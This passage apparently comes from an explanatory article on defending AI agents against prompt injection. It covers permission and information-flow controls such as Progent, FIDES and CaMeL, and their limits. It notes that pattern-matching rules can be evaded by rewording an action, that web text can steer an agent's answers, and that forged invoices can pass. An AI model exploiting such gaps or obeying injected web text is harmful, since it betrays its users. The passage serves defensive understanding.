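Yang mentions three systems that apply this principle. Progent gives an agent explicit permissions that specify which tools it may use and what details it may pass to them. FIDES tracks which information came from an untrusted source and applies fixed rules to how the agent may use it, so an assistant could read an address on a web page without being allowed to send confidential files there. CaMeL has the agent work through restricted code and, before every tool use, checks what each piece of information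 may be used for.

These controls can stop an attack without recognising it. A permission system, for example, can block an agent from sending a file somewhere it shouldn't, and an attacker can't get past it by rewording the instruction, as they might with a filter. The controls must check the action itself, though. The fixed rules in Yang's test matched patterns in text, so an attacker could get around them by writing the same action differently.

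Permissions can't prevent harm an agent does through actions they allow. Text on a web page can still cause an assistant to write a misleading summary, and many of the successful attacks in *BrowseSafe++* changed only the agent's answer. An agent with broad duties needs broad permissions. If its job is to pay invoices, it has to be able to send money, and a forged invoice may look like a real one. The developer can require a person to approve each payment, which is safer but leaves people with some of the work the agent was supposed to save them.

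Permissions also do little to stop a user who wants dangerous information, because the answer itself is harmful. A chatbot with no tools can still explain how to make a weapon. The developer has to rely instead on the model's refusals and filters, on controlling who can use it, or on the model lacking that information.
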